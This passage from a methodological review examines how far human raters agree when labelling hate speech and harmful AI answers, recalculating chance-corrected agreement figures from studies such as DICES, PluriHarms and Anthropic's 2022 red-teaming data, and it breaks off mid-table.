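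After calculating the 0.93, Röttger and colleagues dropped 173 cases, including 22 that had caused disagreement and others from the same templates. Their earlier decision to write only cases with one clear label was a more important selection. They left out humour, for instance, because the campaigners they interviewed and the research literature showed no broad consensus on when a joke is hateful.

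*HATEMOJI* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a similar suite of 3,930 texts to test detection of hate expressed with emoji. Three raters followed detailed rules. After the first round, the researchers reviewed every case that had caused disagreement or that a rater had marked as unrealistic, and replaced 119 of them. Agreement on the final set was 0.85 on Randolph's kappa, which fixes chance agreement at one half when there are two labels and so is never lower than Fleiss's kappa for the same data.

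| Study | Year | Items | Raters per item | Labels | Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wulczyn and colleagues | 2016 | 115,737 Wikipedia comments | 10 or more | attack or not | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 |
| Ross and colleagues, researchers | 2017 | 541 tweets | 2 | hate speech or not | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.38 |
| Ross and colleagues, internet users | 2017 | 20 tweets | 25 or 31 | two yes/no questions and a 6-point scale | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.18–0.29 |
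| Rahman and colleagues | 2021 | 4,725 tweets | 3 | hateful or not | Fleiss's kappa | 0.16 |
| Atil and colleagues | 2025 | 11,498 texts | varied, from a team of 6 | toxic or not | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.56 |
| *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets* | 2025 | 500 tweets | whole team | offensive or not | Fleiss's kappa | 0.81 |
| Tonneau and colleagues | 2026 | 540,000 tweets | 3 | hateful, offensive, neutral | Fleiss's kappa | 0.50 |
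| Kaur and colleagues | 2026 | 158 song segments | 4 | toxic or not | Fleiss's kappa | 0.65 |
| Röttger and colleagues | 2020 | 3,901 written cases | 5 | hateful or not | Fleiss's kappa | 0.93 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2021 | 3,930 written cases | 3 | hateful or not | Randolph's kappa | 0.85 |

### How the choice of items raises agreement

The raters whose agreement was 0.93 were not necessarily better than those whose agreement was 0.50. Tonneau's raters were also trained and followed a written policy, and the researchers made them redo any batch in which they missed a planted example. Their extra label may account for some of the gap, but they were also judging whatever people had posted that day.

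The choice of posts alone can change measured agreement. Suppose three raters judge 1,000 posts. All three call 100 hateful and 700 acceptable, and they split two to one on the other 200, with the majority calling half of those hateful and half acceptable. A researcher could change this set of posts in two ways without any rater changing a label.

| | Raw agreement | Share of labels that are "hateful" | Fleiss's kappa |
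|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 posts | 87% | 20% | 0.58 |
| 100 disputed posts removed | 93% | 17% | 0.73 |
| 200 harmless posts swapped for blatantly hateful ones | 87% | 40% | 0.72 |

Removing all the disputed posts would raise kappa to 1. The swap in the last row doesn't change raw agreement, and kappa rises only because hateful posts are no longer rare.

Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, reviewed 135 hate speech datasets and found nine whose creators had thrown away items that raters disagreed about. The creators of 73 had searched for posts by keyword, which usually increases the share of hateful ones. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of tweets in African languages, reports Randolph's kappas from 0.46 to 0.81 and suggests that the values for Kinyarwanda and Twi were highest because its creators had gathered only potentially abusive tweets in those languages. Searching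 by keyword doesn't guarantee agreement, though. Ross and colleagues searched by hashtag and still got an agreement score of 0.38, perhaps because arguments about refugees contain many borderline remarks.

Researchers can also choose raters by how much they agree with each other. *A multilingual dataset for offensive language and hate speech detection* (2024), which covers Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, accepted a set of raters only if its agreement was at least 60%. Agreement figures published under such a rule are partly a result of it.

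Strict guidelines should also raise agreement, because raters who disagree about what is hateful can still agree on whether something breaks a rule. The evidence from these datasets is mixed. The two test suites combined training with clear cases, so the effect of the training alone is unknown. Tonneau's raters had a detailed policy and reached only 0.50, and *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) describes a 2017 study in which agreement was low despite detailed guidelines, especially for aggressiveness and offensiveness. Clear items probably matter more than clear rules, but none of these studies varied the two separately.

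### Datasets with no published figure

Many dataset creators publish no agreement figure. *Toxic language detection* (2023), a systematic review of Arabic datasets, found no figure in 15 of the 54 manually labelled works it examined. The others used at least five different measures, and a few gave a number without naming the measure. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) cites an earlier review by Poletto and colleagues, in which only about two thirds of datasets came with an agreement figure. Wang and colleagues looked at quality checks rather than agreement figures, and found that the creators of 69 of their 135 datasets described no checks or described them unclearly.

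Agreement figures are even scarcer for single languages within multilingual datasets. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited 25 portions of datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. Only six had their own agreement figure, and one of those was for sentiment labels, not harm. At least one portion had no figure because asking several people to label the same abuse would have exposed more people to it.

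Researchers who found poor agreement also have less reason to publish it, so the published values may be somewhat flattering.

### Severity, particular items or carelessness

Two raters who agree on 80 of 100 posts, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.52, could disagree on the other 20 for different reasons. One rater may be stricter, flagging 40 posts while the other flags 20 of those 40. Or each may flag 30 posts, with only 20 in common, because they have settled and conflicting views about particular posts. Careless clicking could produce those same counts even if the raters held identical views.

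The same kappa of 0.52 can result from differences in strictness, settled differences of opinion, or carelessness. Publishing how many posts each rater flagged would reveal differences in strictness, which a company could reduce by training its raters to apply the same threshold. Distinguishing settled views from carelessness would still require the same people to judge the same posts again.

Researchers sometimes attribute low agreement to a single cause. The lowest value in Onuoha's audit, a kappa of 0.13, came from Kenyan passages that local fact-checkers had graded as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. Onuoha and colleagues argue that agreement was low because these categories don't match any distinction the raters share. This is plausible, but agreement could also have been low if the raters understood the categories perfectly and differed in how strictly they applied them. Rahman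 and colleagues have better grounds for concluding that carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement among their raters, because in 94.5% of cases a rater's final verdict on a tweet was consistent with that rater's answers to more specific questions about it.

An agreement coefficient also describes only the team that produced it. In Tonneau's study, three people labeled the general English sample and reached 0.42, while another three labeled the United States sample and reached 0.64. The gap may come from differences between the tweets or between the teams. Agreement within a group also doesn't show how strict the group is. In *Multi3Hate* (2024), a study of memes, Chinese and American raters had similar alphas, 0.43 and 0.47, but the Chinese raters called 63% of the memes hateful and the Americans 51%.

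Agreement among raters also doesn't show the effect of the instructions when everyone has the same ones. For *Explain the Flag* (2026), raters relabeled tweets from existing datasets under a new definition of hate speech. The French raters agreed with each other most (alpha of 0.74, against 0.65 for Greek and 0.54 for English), yet their labels matched those in the original French dataset especially poorly.

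## Agreement among raters in AI safety training datasets

Rating AI answers is harder than rating tweets, because raters have to read a whole conversation and often guess what somebody might do with the answer. Their agreement is nevertheless in a similar range, with most chance-corrected coefficients between about 0.25 and 0.55 and two recent exceptions near 0.8. The best-known figures date from 2022 and mostly measure something other than the harm judgments used to train models to refuse.

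### Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures from 2022

When Anthropic's researchers chose between pairs of answers that its crowdworkers had already judged, they made the same choice about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues called this agreement poor. To compare it with the coefficients in the previous section, we have to correct for chance. If each rater picks the first answer about half the time, chance agreement is 50% and the formula for kappa becomes

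κ = (A − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2A − 1

so 63% becomes 0.26. The comparison used only about 320 examples, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.37.

Assuming that two raters would agree 50% of the time by chance is reasonable when they choose between two answers, because the better answer should be equally likely to come first or second. The assumption doesn't work for safe/unsafe labels, because chance agreement rises above 50% when one label is rarer than the other.

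The 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers is based on 320 examples from a test set that mixed choices about helpfulness with choices about harm. In the data behind that test set, 44,000 of 140,000 choices concerned harm, so a sample with the same mix would contain only about 100 harm choices. Agreement on those 100 could have been much higher or lower than 63%. For example, it would have been about 70% if the two groups agreed on 60% of the helpfulness choices, but only 48%, no better than guessing, if they agreed on 70% of them.

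The sample may also have been unusually hard. Anthropic's reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices several percentage points less accurately on these examples than on the full test set. But Anthropic had already discarded the comparisons that crowdworkers marked as closest, which should have raised agreement. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, probably because it was trained on many crowdworkers' choices, while each label reflected one person's.

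Some of the unreliable labels in Anthropic's data have nothing to do with harm. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) examines a subset of the examples and traces many of these labels to subjective requests, such as travel recommendations, and others to poor answers. The quality of these labels still matters because other developers have used the data widely. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, counts more than 200 models trained on it and criticises the dataset for not defining harmlessness properly.

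Anthropic's red-teaming data come closer to measuring agreement about harm. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers to make language models behave badly. After each conversation, the crowdworker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Three reviewers then rated 1,000 of the conversations on the same scale. Fleiss's kappa among the crowdworker and the three reviewers was 0.32.

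The scale accounts for part of this low value. Fleiss's kappa ignores the order of the scores, so a 3 and a 4 count as disagreeing as much as a 0 and a 4. When Ganguli and colleagues counted scores of 3 and 4 as success and lower scores as failure, kappa rose to 0.49. When they also left out the attacker's rating, it rose to 0.55.

The last increase implies that the attackers agreed with the reviewers less than the reviewers agreed with each other. Four people form six pairs, and three of those pairs include the attacker. If the three reviewer pairs average 0.55 and all six average 0.49, the pairs with the attacker average about 0.43, assuming that everyone reported success at similar rates. The attackers knew what they had been trying to get, and some may have judged their own success generously. This is a problem for training because the attackers also chose which answer was more harmful,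 and the reward model learned from those choices.

Attack success differs from harm, since a reviewer might agree that an attacker had obtained the insult they wanted and still consider it trivial. Ganguli and colleagues asked the crowdworkers how harmful and actionable the answers were, but saw no clear signal and did not report the results. They also doubted that crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to judge an answer about making methamphetamine.

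OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT are higher. The contractors who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, whose labels OpenAI did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. These convert to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. OpenAI screened the first group partly for agreement with its own researchers and did not screen the second, so the screening apparently didn't make raters agree with each other more.

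These contractors judged which answer was better overall, and OpenAI had told the training group to put helpfulness first. Only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained sensitive content, so the contractors could have disagreed about all of them and still agreed on 93% of the total. The 72.6% therefore mostly measures agreement about ordinary requests, such as summaries and story ideas.

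### Agreement about harm in newer datasets

Several recent studies measured agreement about harm itself. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, looked for difficult prompts. They trained three small classifiers on part of WildGuardMix, an existing safety dataset, and applied them to the rest. They kept the prompts that the classifiers rated, on average, 35 to 65% likely to be harmful. Six university students labeled these as completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful. Their dataset, AIMS, contains 1,275 prompts, of which 225 have labels from more than one student. On those 225, Cohen's kappa was 0.55 after Ferrao and colleagues merged the four labels into safe and harmful.

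Ferrao and colleagues write that most disagreements were between neighbouring labels and did not cross the safe/harmful boundary. But the neighbouring labels "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are on opposite sides of that boundary. If the students called about half the prompts harmful, a kappa of 0.55 means that more than a fifth of the label pairs fell on opposite sides. True agreement on difficult prompts may be lower still, because the students could flag a prompt for removal if it was too ambiguous, nonsensical or a repeat. Ferrao and colleagues removed 11% of the original labels, mostly for these reasons.

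The students also disagreed with WildGuardMix, reversing its label on 27.5% of the prompts. They changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe, so greater strictness alone can't explain the disagreement.

Agreement was lower on harms to people with disabilities. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), four raters with relevant experience labeled 525 answers from three language models as harmful or safe, with two raters per answer. Each answer's two raters agreed 72.8% of the time, almost the same percentage as InstructGPT's contractors, but the mean kappa was only 0.31.

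The difference comes from the base rate. The published percentages imply that both raters said "harmful" for about 67 answers, both said "safe" for 315, and they disagreed on 143. The raters therefore used the label "harmful" about 26% of the time, so they would agree 61% of the time by chance, not 50%. When one rater called an answer harmful, the other agreed less than half the time.

Agreement was lowest on answers that might express pity (kappa of 0.09) or ignore a disability where it was relevant (erasure, 0.18). It was highest on physical harm and stereotyping. Kim and colleagues argue that the disability community itself disagrees about pity and erasure, and that vague guidelines can't explain the low agreement because the same guidelines produced agreement on clear cases. This is plausible, but the kappas for pity and erasure are each based on only about 30 answers.

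Differences in how severely the raters judged probably contributed too. When all four raters scored the harmfulness of the prompts from 1 to 5, the median score was 2 for one rater and 4 for another, even though they ranked the categories of harm almost identically. Krippendorff's alpha for these scores was 0.63.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, found much higher agreement about AI agents that operate phones. Two experts judged whether an agent's next action at a risky moment, such as on a payment screen, was safe, unsafe or a failure to do anything useful. They agreed on 86% of 158 representative actions (kappa 0.78) and 85% of 40 borderline ones (kappa 0.75).

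These judgments were more concrete than most because a written protocol defined what the agent could do without asking the user, and the experts could see which button the agent had tried to press. They often had to decide whether the agent had done anything relevant, which doesn't require judging harm. There were also only 40 borderline cases, and the 95% confidence interval for kappa on them runs from 0.57 to 0.91, so the data can't rule out that borderline cases lower agreement.

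### Low agreement on one model's answers

The highest alpha, 0.80, comes from *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025). They collected 726 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, half of them text only and half with images, and sent each to four models. Seventeen raters scored the 2,904 answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). The raters differed little in how readily they judged answers harmful. In the study's statistical model of which answers counted as harmful, the variance between raters was 0.43, compared with 3.67 between prompts.

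Alpha varied a great deal between the four models, however.

| Model | Share of answers rated harmful | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0.82 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 0.79 |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 11% | 0.53 |

The four alphas average only 0.71. The overall alpha is higher because combining scores for a fairly safe model with scores for a much more harmful one widens their spread, which raises alpha even if the raters are no more careful.

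A narrow spread could similarly explain the low value for Claude, since raters found so few of its answers harmful. But GPT-4o's answers were also rarely harmful, and they had the highest alpha. A rough calculation shows how much the spread could matter. If a share *p* of answers is harmful, the variance of a harmful/harmless label is p(1 − p), which is 0.154 for GPT-4o and 0.098 for Claude. GPT-4o's alpha of 0.818 means that disagreement among its raters was 0.182 of what chance would produce. If the raters had disagreed by the same absolute amount about Claude's answers, its alpha would have been

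1 − 0.182 × 0.154 / 0.098 = 0.71

The narrower spread therefore accounts for a little over a third of the drop from 0.82 to 0.53. This estimate is rough because the raters used five levels, not two.

Van Doren and Ford instead attribute the drop to Claude's frequent refusals. Raters who gave an answer a 1 also marked whether it was a flat refusal, and more than half of the disagreements about Claude were over whether an answer was a refusal or a harmless reply. These disagreements, which were not about harm, could have lowered alpha only if the calculation treated refusals as a separate level, as in their charts of disagreements. If the calculation used the plain five-point scale, where refusals and harmless replies both score 1, the raters must have disagreed more about the harm in Claude's answers than in GPT-4o's. Recalculating alpha with refusals and harmless replies merged would settle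 whether the refusals caused the drop.

Narrow spreads will probably lower more coefficients as models improve and harmful answers become rarer.

| Study | Year | What raters judged | Who was compared | Percent agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | better answer, helpfulness and harm mixed | researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 0.26 (converted) |
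| InstructGPT, training raters | 2022 | better answer overall | contractors | 72.6% | 0.45 (converted) |
| InstructGPT, held-out raters | 2022 | better answer overall | contractors | 77.3% | 0.55 (converted) |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 2022 | success of an attack, 5 levels | attacker and 3 reviewers | – | 0.32 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 2022 | success of an attack, 2 levels | 3 reviewers | – | 0.55 |
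| Van Doren and Ford | 2025 | harm of an answer, 5 levels | 17 raters | – | 0.80 |
| Ferrao and colleagues | 2026 | prompt safe or harmful | students | – | 0.55 |
| Kim and colleagues | 2026 | answer safe or harmful | pairs from a team of 4 | 72.8% | 0.31 |
| Tang and colleagues, representative | 2026 | action safe, unsafe or useless | 2 experts | 86.1% | 0.78 |
| Tang and colleagues, borderline | 2026 | action safe, unsafe or useless | 2 experts | 85.0% | 0.75 |

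The table leaves out BeaverTails and Safe RLHF, which bear on the value of detailed rules, and DICES and PluriHarms, in which large panels judged the same items. Later sections cover them.

### Why borderline prompts lower agreement

Suppose 90% of raters would call a prompt harmful for half the prompts in a dataset, and 10% would for the other half. Two raters chosen at random agree on any prompt with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, which gives a kappa of 0.64. If the shares are instead 60% and 40%, the two raters agree only 52% of the time, and kappa falls to 0.04. The prompts in the second dataset hardly differ in how harmful people find them, so nearly all the variation in the labels comes from which raters labeled them.

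The kappa of 0.55 for AIMS looks surprisingly high by comparison, probably because Ferrao and colleagues chose prompts that were borderline for classifiers, and people found many of them clear. In about 40% of label pairs, both students chose "completely harmful" or both chose "completely safe". Many of the prompts were probably hard for a classifier because someone had disguised the request. WildGuardMix marks 70% of them as adversarial, and the students changed a label from safe to harmful more often for those prompts (18.7%) than for the others (7.0%).

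Labels on borderline prompts also matter most in training. The standard method for training a classifier on safe/harmful labels adjusts its score in proportion to the difference between the label (1 for harmful, 0 for safe) and the predicted probability of harm. If the classifier already gives a prompt a 99% probability of being harmful, the label "harmful" produces an adjustment of 0.01. At 50%, the adjustment is fifty times as large, and the rater's label determines whether the score rises or falls. Mislabeling the first prompt "safe" would produce a larger adjustment still, 0.99, but raters rarely make that mistake on clear prompts.

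Likewise, almost any set of raters would train a model to answer a question about the weather and refuse one about trafficking children. Their disagreements affect whether the model helps the fireworks crew from the first section, or whether it complies with a dangerous request presented as fiction.

High agreement across a whole dataset can hide this problem. Suppose raters always agree on 80% of the prompts, half of which are harmful, and guess at random on the rest. They agree on 90% of all the labels, and kappa is 0.80, which meets the strict standard in computational linguistics. But their labels for the other 20% of the prompts contain no information. Developers would learn more from a separate agreement figure for borderline prompts, like the one Tang and colleagues published, but based on far more than 40 cases.

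### Missing agreement figures

Nobody appears to have counted how often papers on AI alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, leave out agreement figures. The reviews of hate speech datasets in the previous section found no agreement figures for roughly 30% of datasets, but the rate for alignment papers could be quite different.

Even studies that publish an agreement figure often measure it on only part of their data. Anthropic's harm choices had only one verdict each, so its researchers had to relabel a sample to measure agreement. In AIMS, more than 80% of the prompts have only one student's label. Tang and colleagues measured agreement about the agents' actions, but the people who had earlier checked the benchmark's cases could see the initial label, so their judgments were not independent. Kim and colleagues plan to publish their prompts and the models' answers but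 not the individual labels, to protect the raters' privacy, so other researchers won't be able to calculate how much of the disagreement came from severity.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that the field has improved its methods for processing human feedback without checking what the feedback measures. People often form a preference only when asked for one, so a label may not reflect any settled view. The paper recommends building checks for this into the datasets and publishing measures of validity alongside measures of performance.

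## Studies in which every rater judges every item

A crossed design, in which every rater judges every item, can separate the harmfulness of the items from the severity of the raters. Suppose one rater flags 20 prompts out of 100 as harmful, and another flags 40 out of a different 100. The second rater may be stricter, or may have received more harmful prompts. If both judge the same 100 prompts, the gap measures their difference in severity, because the prompts can't explain it. Likewise, if the same people rate every prompt, an unusually strict set of raters can't explain why one prompt has a higher average score than another. Subtracting the effects of items and raters from the ratings leaves the residual, which is the variation that neither explains.

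Few datasets of harm ratings have this design, because the number of judgments needed is the number of raters times the number of items. DICES-350 and PluriHarms are two large datasets that do. In both, each rater judged each item only once, so the residual can't be split further.

### DICES-350 and PluriHarms

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. For the smaller of their two sets, DICES-350, each of 123 raters in the United States judged the chatbot's last answer in all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 raters and 36,400 ratings, of which 33% were "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

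These raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, and a single "yes" was enough to label an answer unsafe. The label therefore covers promoting a celebrity as well as inciting hatred, and two raters can both label an answer unsafe for unrelated reasons.

The rule also magnifies small differences in severity between raters. Suppose one rater says "yes" to 1% of the questions about harmless answers and another says "yes" to 2%. If each rater's responses to the questions are independent of one another, the first rater will call 15% of the harmless answers unsafe and the second will call 28% unsafe.

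The larger set, DICES-990, contains 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each. Its 173 raters lived in India and the United States, and each judged only some of the conversations, so the set isn't crossed.

*PluriHarms* had 100 raters judge 150 requests, rather than answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. A language model first wrote 11 versions, from benign to clearly harmful, of each of 5,692 risky requests. An algorithm then picked 150 of the 62,612 results, favouring borderline ones. Almost two thirds of those chosen had intended harm levels from 0.4 to 0.6, and only 2% were at either extreme. One prompt that divided raters asked which objects the academic literature mentions most often in cases of self-harm.

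Raters had to assume that the AI system would respond helpfully and accurately, so they did not need to guess whether it would refuse. Each rater saw the prompts in a different random order, which prevented fatigue from making particular prompts look more or less harmful. The researchers excluded eight people who failed attention checks. The remaining raters scored three plainly harmful test prompts 92 on average and three plainly harmless ones 7, so they evidently understood the scale.

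PluriHarms has so many borderline prompts that its reliability coefficients should be lower than those of a dataset with more clear cases.

### Conversations and severity in DICES

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed both DICES sets together, with 101,286 ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 raters. It used a multilevel model, a regression with a separate adjustment for each conversation and for each rater's severity. These adjustments raise or lower a hidden score for how unsafe the answer seems, and two thresholds divide that score into "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe".

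In the simplest version of the model, rater and conversation together explained 59% of the variance in the hidden score. The other 41% consists of rater-by-conversation interaction, effects of the occasion, and error. *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (2024), a version of the paper published a year later, also reports 59%.

Neither version says how much of the 59% comes from raters and how much from conversations, but we can estimate the split. The 2023 paper lists a standard deviation of 2.44 for conversations and 2.33 for raters, both in exponentiated form. Their logarithms are 0.89 and 0.85, and squaring these gives variances of 0.79 and 0.71. This kind of model fixes the residual variance at 1, so the shares are

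conversation = 0.79 / (0.79 + 0.71 + 1) = 32%

rater severity = 0.71 / (0.79 + 0.71 + 1) = 28%

residual = 1 / (0.79 + 0.71 + 1) = 40%

The first two add up to 60%, close to the published 59%. Without the logarithms they would add up to 92%, so the listed values are almost certainly exponentiated.

A rater's severity strongly affects individual labels. According to the model's thresholds, an average rater has a 17% chance of calling an average conversation unsafe. For a rater one standard deviation stricter, the chance is 45%, and for a rater one standard deviation more lenient, it is 4%. About one rater in six is at least that strict, and about one in six is at least that lenient. Replacing the average rater with the strict one changes the chance of an unsafe label about as much as replacing the average conversation with one that is worse than five sixths of the others.

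Nearly two thirds of the ratings come from DICES-990, which weakens the estimate somewhat. The model can still separate a rater's severity from a conversation's harmfulness in that set, because each rater judged hundreds of conversations that many others also judged, but the estimate depends more on the model's assumptions. Homan and colleagues also fitted the model to the conversations that experts had graded for degree of harm. About 64% of those ratings come from the crossed set, and the same calculation gives 27% for conversations, 30% for severity and 43% for the residual. The two estimates are close, so the mixed design is probably not distorting them much.

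Some of the residual could arise because some raters react more strongly than others to serious harm. Homan and colleagues tested this by letting the effect of the experts' harm grade vary by rater, but the explained variance rose only from 55.0% to 55.2%. Disagreement about particular conversations must therefore come mostly from other sources, such as different views on particular topics, or from error.

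### Minimum shares in PluriHarms

*PluriHarms* doesn't report variance components or an intraclass correlation, but its regressions give a minimum for the item component, the share of variance that comes from differences between items. Features of the prompts, such as the kind of harmful action and the values at stake, explained 27% of the variance in ratings. These features are the same for every rater, so they can only explain differences between items, and the item component must be at least 27%. Another regression, which used a language model's internal activations to represent each prompt, explained 39% of the variance and so raises the minimum to 39%.

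Likewise, raters' traits, such as education, political affiliation and experience of online abuse, don't change from prompt to prompt, so on their own they can only explain severity. They accounted for 2% of the variance, or 7% when the regression included combinations of traits. Items therefore account for at least 39% of the variance in PluriHarms and severity for at least 7%, which leaves at most 54% for the residual.

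The regressions are less informative about which features matter. The one that explained 27% used 42 features to describe only 150 prompts, and even 42 meaningless features would have fitted part of the differences between prompts. It also did not account for other differences between prompts, so it treated 100 ratings of one prompt as nearly 100 separate pieces of evidence about its features. Many of its 36 "significant" features may therefore be flukes. The minimum of 39% is safer, because a regression of this kind fits only differences between prompts' average ratings, and averages over 100 people contain little noise.

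PluriHarms also offers some evidence that raters differ in lasting ways that their traits don't capture. GPT-4.1 predicted a rater's scores for 50 prompts with an average error of 20 points when it was shown that rater's scores for the other 100, and 25 points when it was shown the average scores of all raters instead. Some of the improvement must come from how severely each rater scores overall, and some may come from habits such as using only the ends of the scale, so it doesn't measure how much raters hold settled views about particular prompts.

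### How much a rater's identity explains

One DICES conversation has become a standard example of how raters' identity affects their judgments. The user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 70% of Black raters but only 36% of White raters. A company that recruited mostly White raters could easily have gotten a majority verdict of "safe".

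The average gaps are smaller than in this example, which was chosen to illustrate disagreement. According to a Rasch analysis of DICES-350, Asian raters called 39.1% of the conversations unsafe, White raters 28.7%, and all other raters 33.9%. Asian raters were therefore 36% more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe. A Rasch analysis places the severity of raters and the harmfulness of conversations on one scale.

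Even so, race explains very little of the variation in individual labels, and raters in the same group disagree with each other almost as much as raters in general do. The variance of the three groups' rates, weighted by group size, is about 0.0012. The total variance of the unsafe-or-not labels is about 0.22, so the groups account for roughly half a percent of it. Even for the lynching conversation, dividing the raters into White, Black and other accounts for only about 7% of the variance.

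The average differences are also uncertain, because the Rasch analysis compares only 21 Asian raters with 25 White ones. Using a model without interactions on the combined DICES data, Homan and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction, with East Asian raters calling fewer conversations unsafe than White raters did. When they included interactions, the gap depended on gender and on the phase of data collection. Their most striking result, that less educated Indigenous raters were about three times as likely to report content as unsafe, comes from a dataset with ten Indigenous raters, and its 95% interval of 0.79 to 15.71 includes 1, which is compatible with no effect.

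In Homan and colleagues' models with demographic variables, the variables other than the individual rater and conversation explain about 28% of the variance. This share may not reflect identity alone, because the variables include the phase of data collection as well as race, gender, age and education, and different phases used different conversations. The category "South Asian" also combines 92 raters in India with five in the United States, so its effect could reflect country as much as ethnicity.

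The demographic models also appear to use fewer ratings than the simplest model. Their main measure of fit, a sum over all ratings, is 16% smaller, which is about what would happen if the software had dropped the 44 of 252 raters who did not state their race.

A more direct reason to doubt that identity explains 28% of the variance is that the standard deviation of rater severity rose from 0.85 to 0.90 when the demographic variables were added. If identity explained that much, raters of the same background should differ much less in severity than raters in general, and the standard deviation should have fallen.

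Research on social media posts has also found average differences between groups. According to Aroyo and colleagues, Goyal and colleagues found that African American and LGBTQ raters gave significantly different toxicity ratings from raters in neither group. Sap and colleagues had 641 people rate 15 posts and 173 people rate about 600 more. In Homan and colleagues' summary of that study, raters' backgrounds and beliefs were related to how often they flagged anti-Black posts as offensive, but less closely related to how they judged vulgar posts or posts in African American English.

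Findings conflict on how raters' experience of online toxicity relates to their judgments. Kumar and colleagues, whose 17,280 raters judged social media comments, found that people who often saw others being targeted online were less likely to call a comment toxic, but in *PluriHarms*, experience of online toxicity was one of the strongest predictors of higher harm scores. The two studies asked about different experiences and different material, and *PluriHarms* estimated the effect from only 100 raters. A dataset called DIVE has similar data on pictures, covering the safety of text-to-image models.

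In PluriHarms, a regression with prompt features, rater traits and the interactions between them explained about 31% of the variance. Separate regressions explained almost as much in total, 27% from prompt features and 2% from rater traits. The small difference is evidence against the idea that identity mainly affects how people judge particular topics. A developer who knew every rater's age, race, gender and politics would be unable to predict most of their disagreements, but recruiting a varied set of raters can still prevent a systematic error on prompts like the lynching one.

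### The claim that reliability stops at 70%

The Rasch analysis also includes a simulation that seems to show how many raters are enough. It repeatedly drew teams of three to ten DICES-350 raters, in 12 combinations of size and racial make-up. Average reliability rose from 62.2% for teams of three to 70.3% for teams of ten. Only two combinations reached 70%, and the analysis concludes that 70% is a practical upper bound for AI safety evaluation.

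The simulation can't establish an upper bound on reliability, because reliability was still rising at the largest team size, from 69.0% with eight raters to 69.5% with nine and 70.3% with ten. With 104 raters available, it would have been easy to simulate larger teams until the figure stopped rising.

The 70% seems to be based on agreement between pairs of raters, with no correction for chance. When a third of the labels are "unsafe", two raters labeling at random at that rate would agree about 55% of the time, so 70% may be much weaker agreement than it sounds. It is also not a generalizability coefficient, so it doesn't mean that 30% of the variation in team verdicts is unavoidable noise. If the 62.2% for three raters were such a coefficient, the Spearman–Brown formula would predict 85% for ten raters, far above the 70.3% in the simulation.

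The analysis also recommends diverse teams, because reliability and racial diversity correlated at 0.58 across the simulated teams. But the larger teams were also more diverse, and larger teams are more reliable whatever their composition. Comparing diverse and uniform teams of the same size would separate the two effects.

### How many raters an item needs

Nobody appears to have published a full generalizability study of harm labels, which would estimate every variance component and predict reliability for other numbers of raters. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reports such a study of another subjective task, in which three raters judged the emojis that several language models had chosen for the same sentences. Rater severity accounted for 29% of the variance, the sentences for 7%, the interaction between sentence and rater for 23%, and the remaining error for 33%.

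Those researchers had each rater judge several models' emojis for every sentence, which let them separate the sentence-by-rater interaction from the remaining error without repeated judgments. If a rater was harsh about all the emojis for one sentence, the harshness probably had to do with the sentence. A study of harm could do the same with several models' answers to each prompt. Van Doren and Ford's red-teaming study already has four models' answers to each of its 726 prompts, but the method would work only if the same raters judged all four.

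For now, the partial estimates above are the only basis for calculating how many raters a harm label needs. The absolute coefficient, which suits refusal decisions, requires only the share of the variance that comes from differences between items.

For DICES, the 32% share applies to the hidden score, so two raters' hidden scores for the same conversation correlate at 0.32. A single yes/no label is less reliable. The model's thresholds imply that about 27% of ratings are "unsafe", and splitting the hidden scores at that point gives a correlation of about 0.19 between two raters' labels, which is the reliability of one label.

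A smaller study found a similar value for experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists each rated 360 AI answers to mental health prompts on several five-point scales. For the severity of potential harm, the intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist was 0.186. With only three raters, it is hard to estimate how much psychiatrists differ in strictness, and another three might have agreed considerably better or worse.

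| Ratings | Item's share of variance | Raters needed for 0.80 | Raters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
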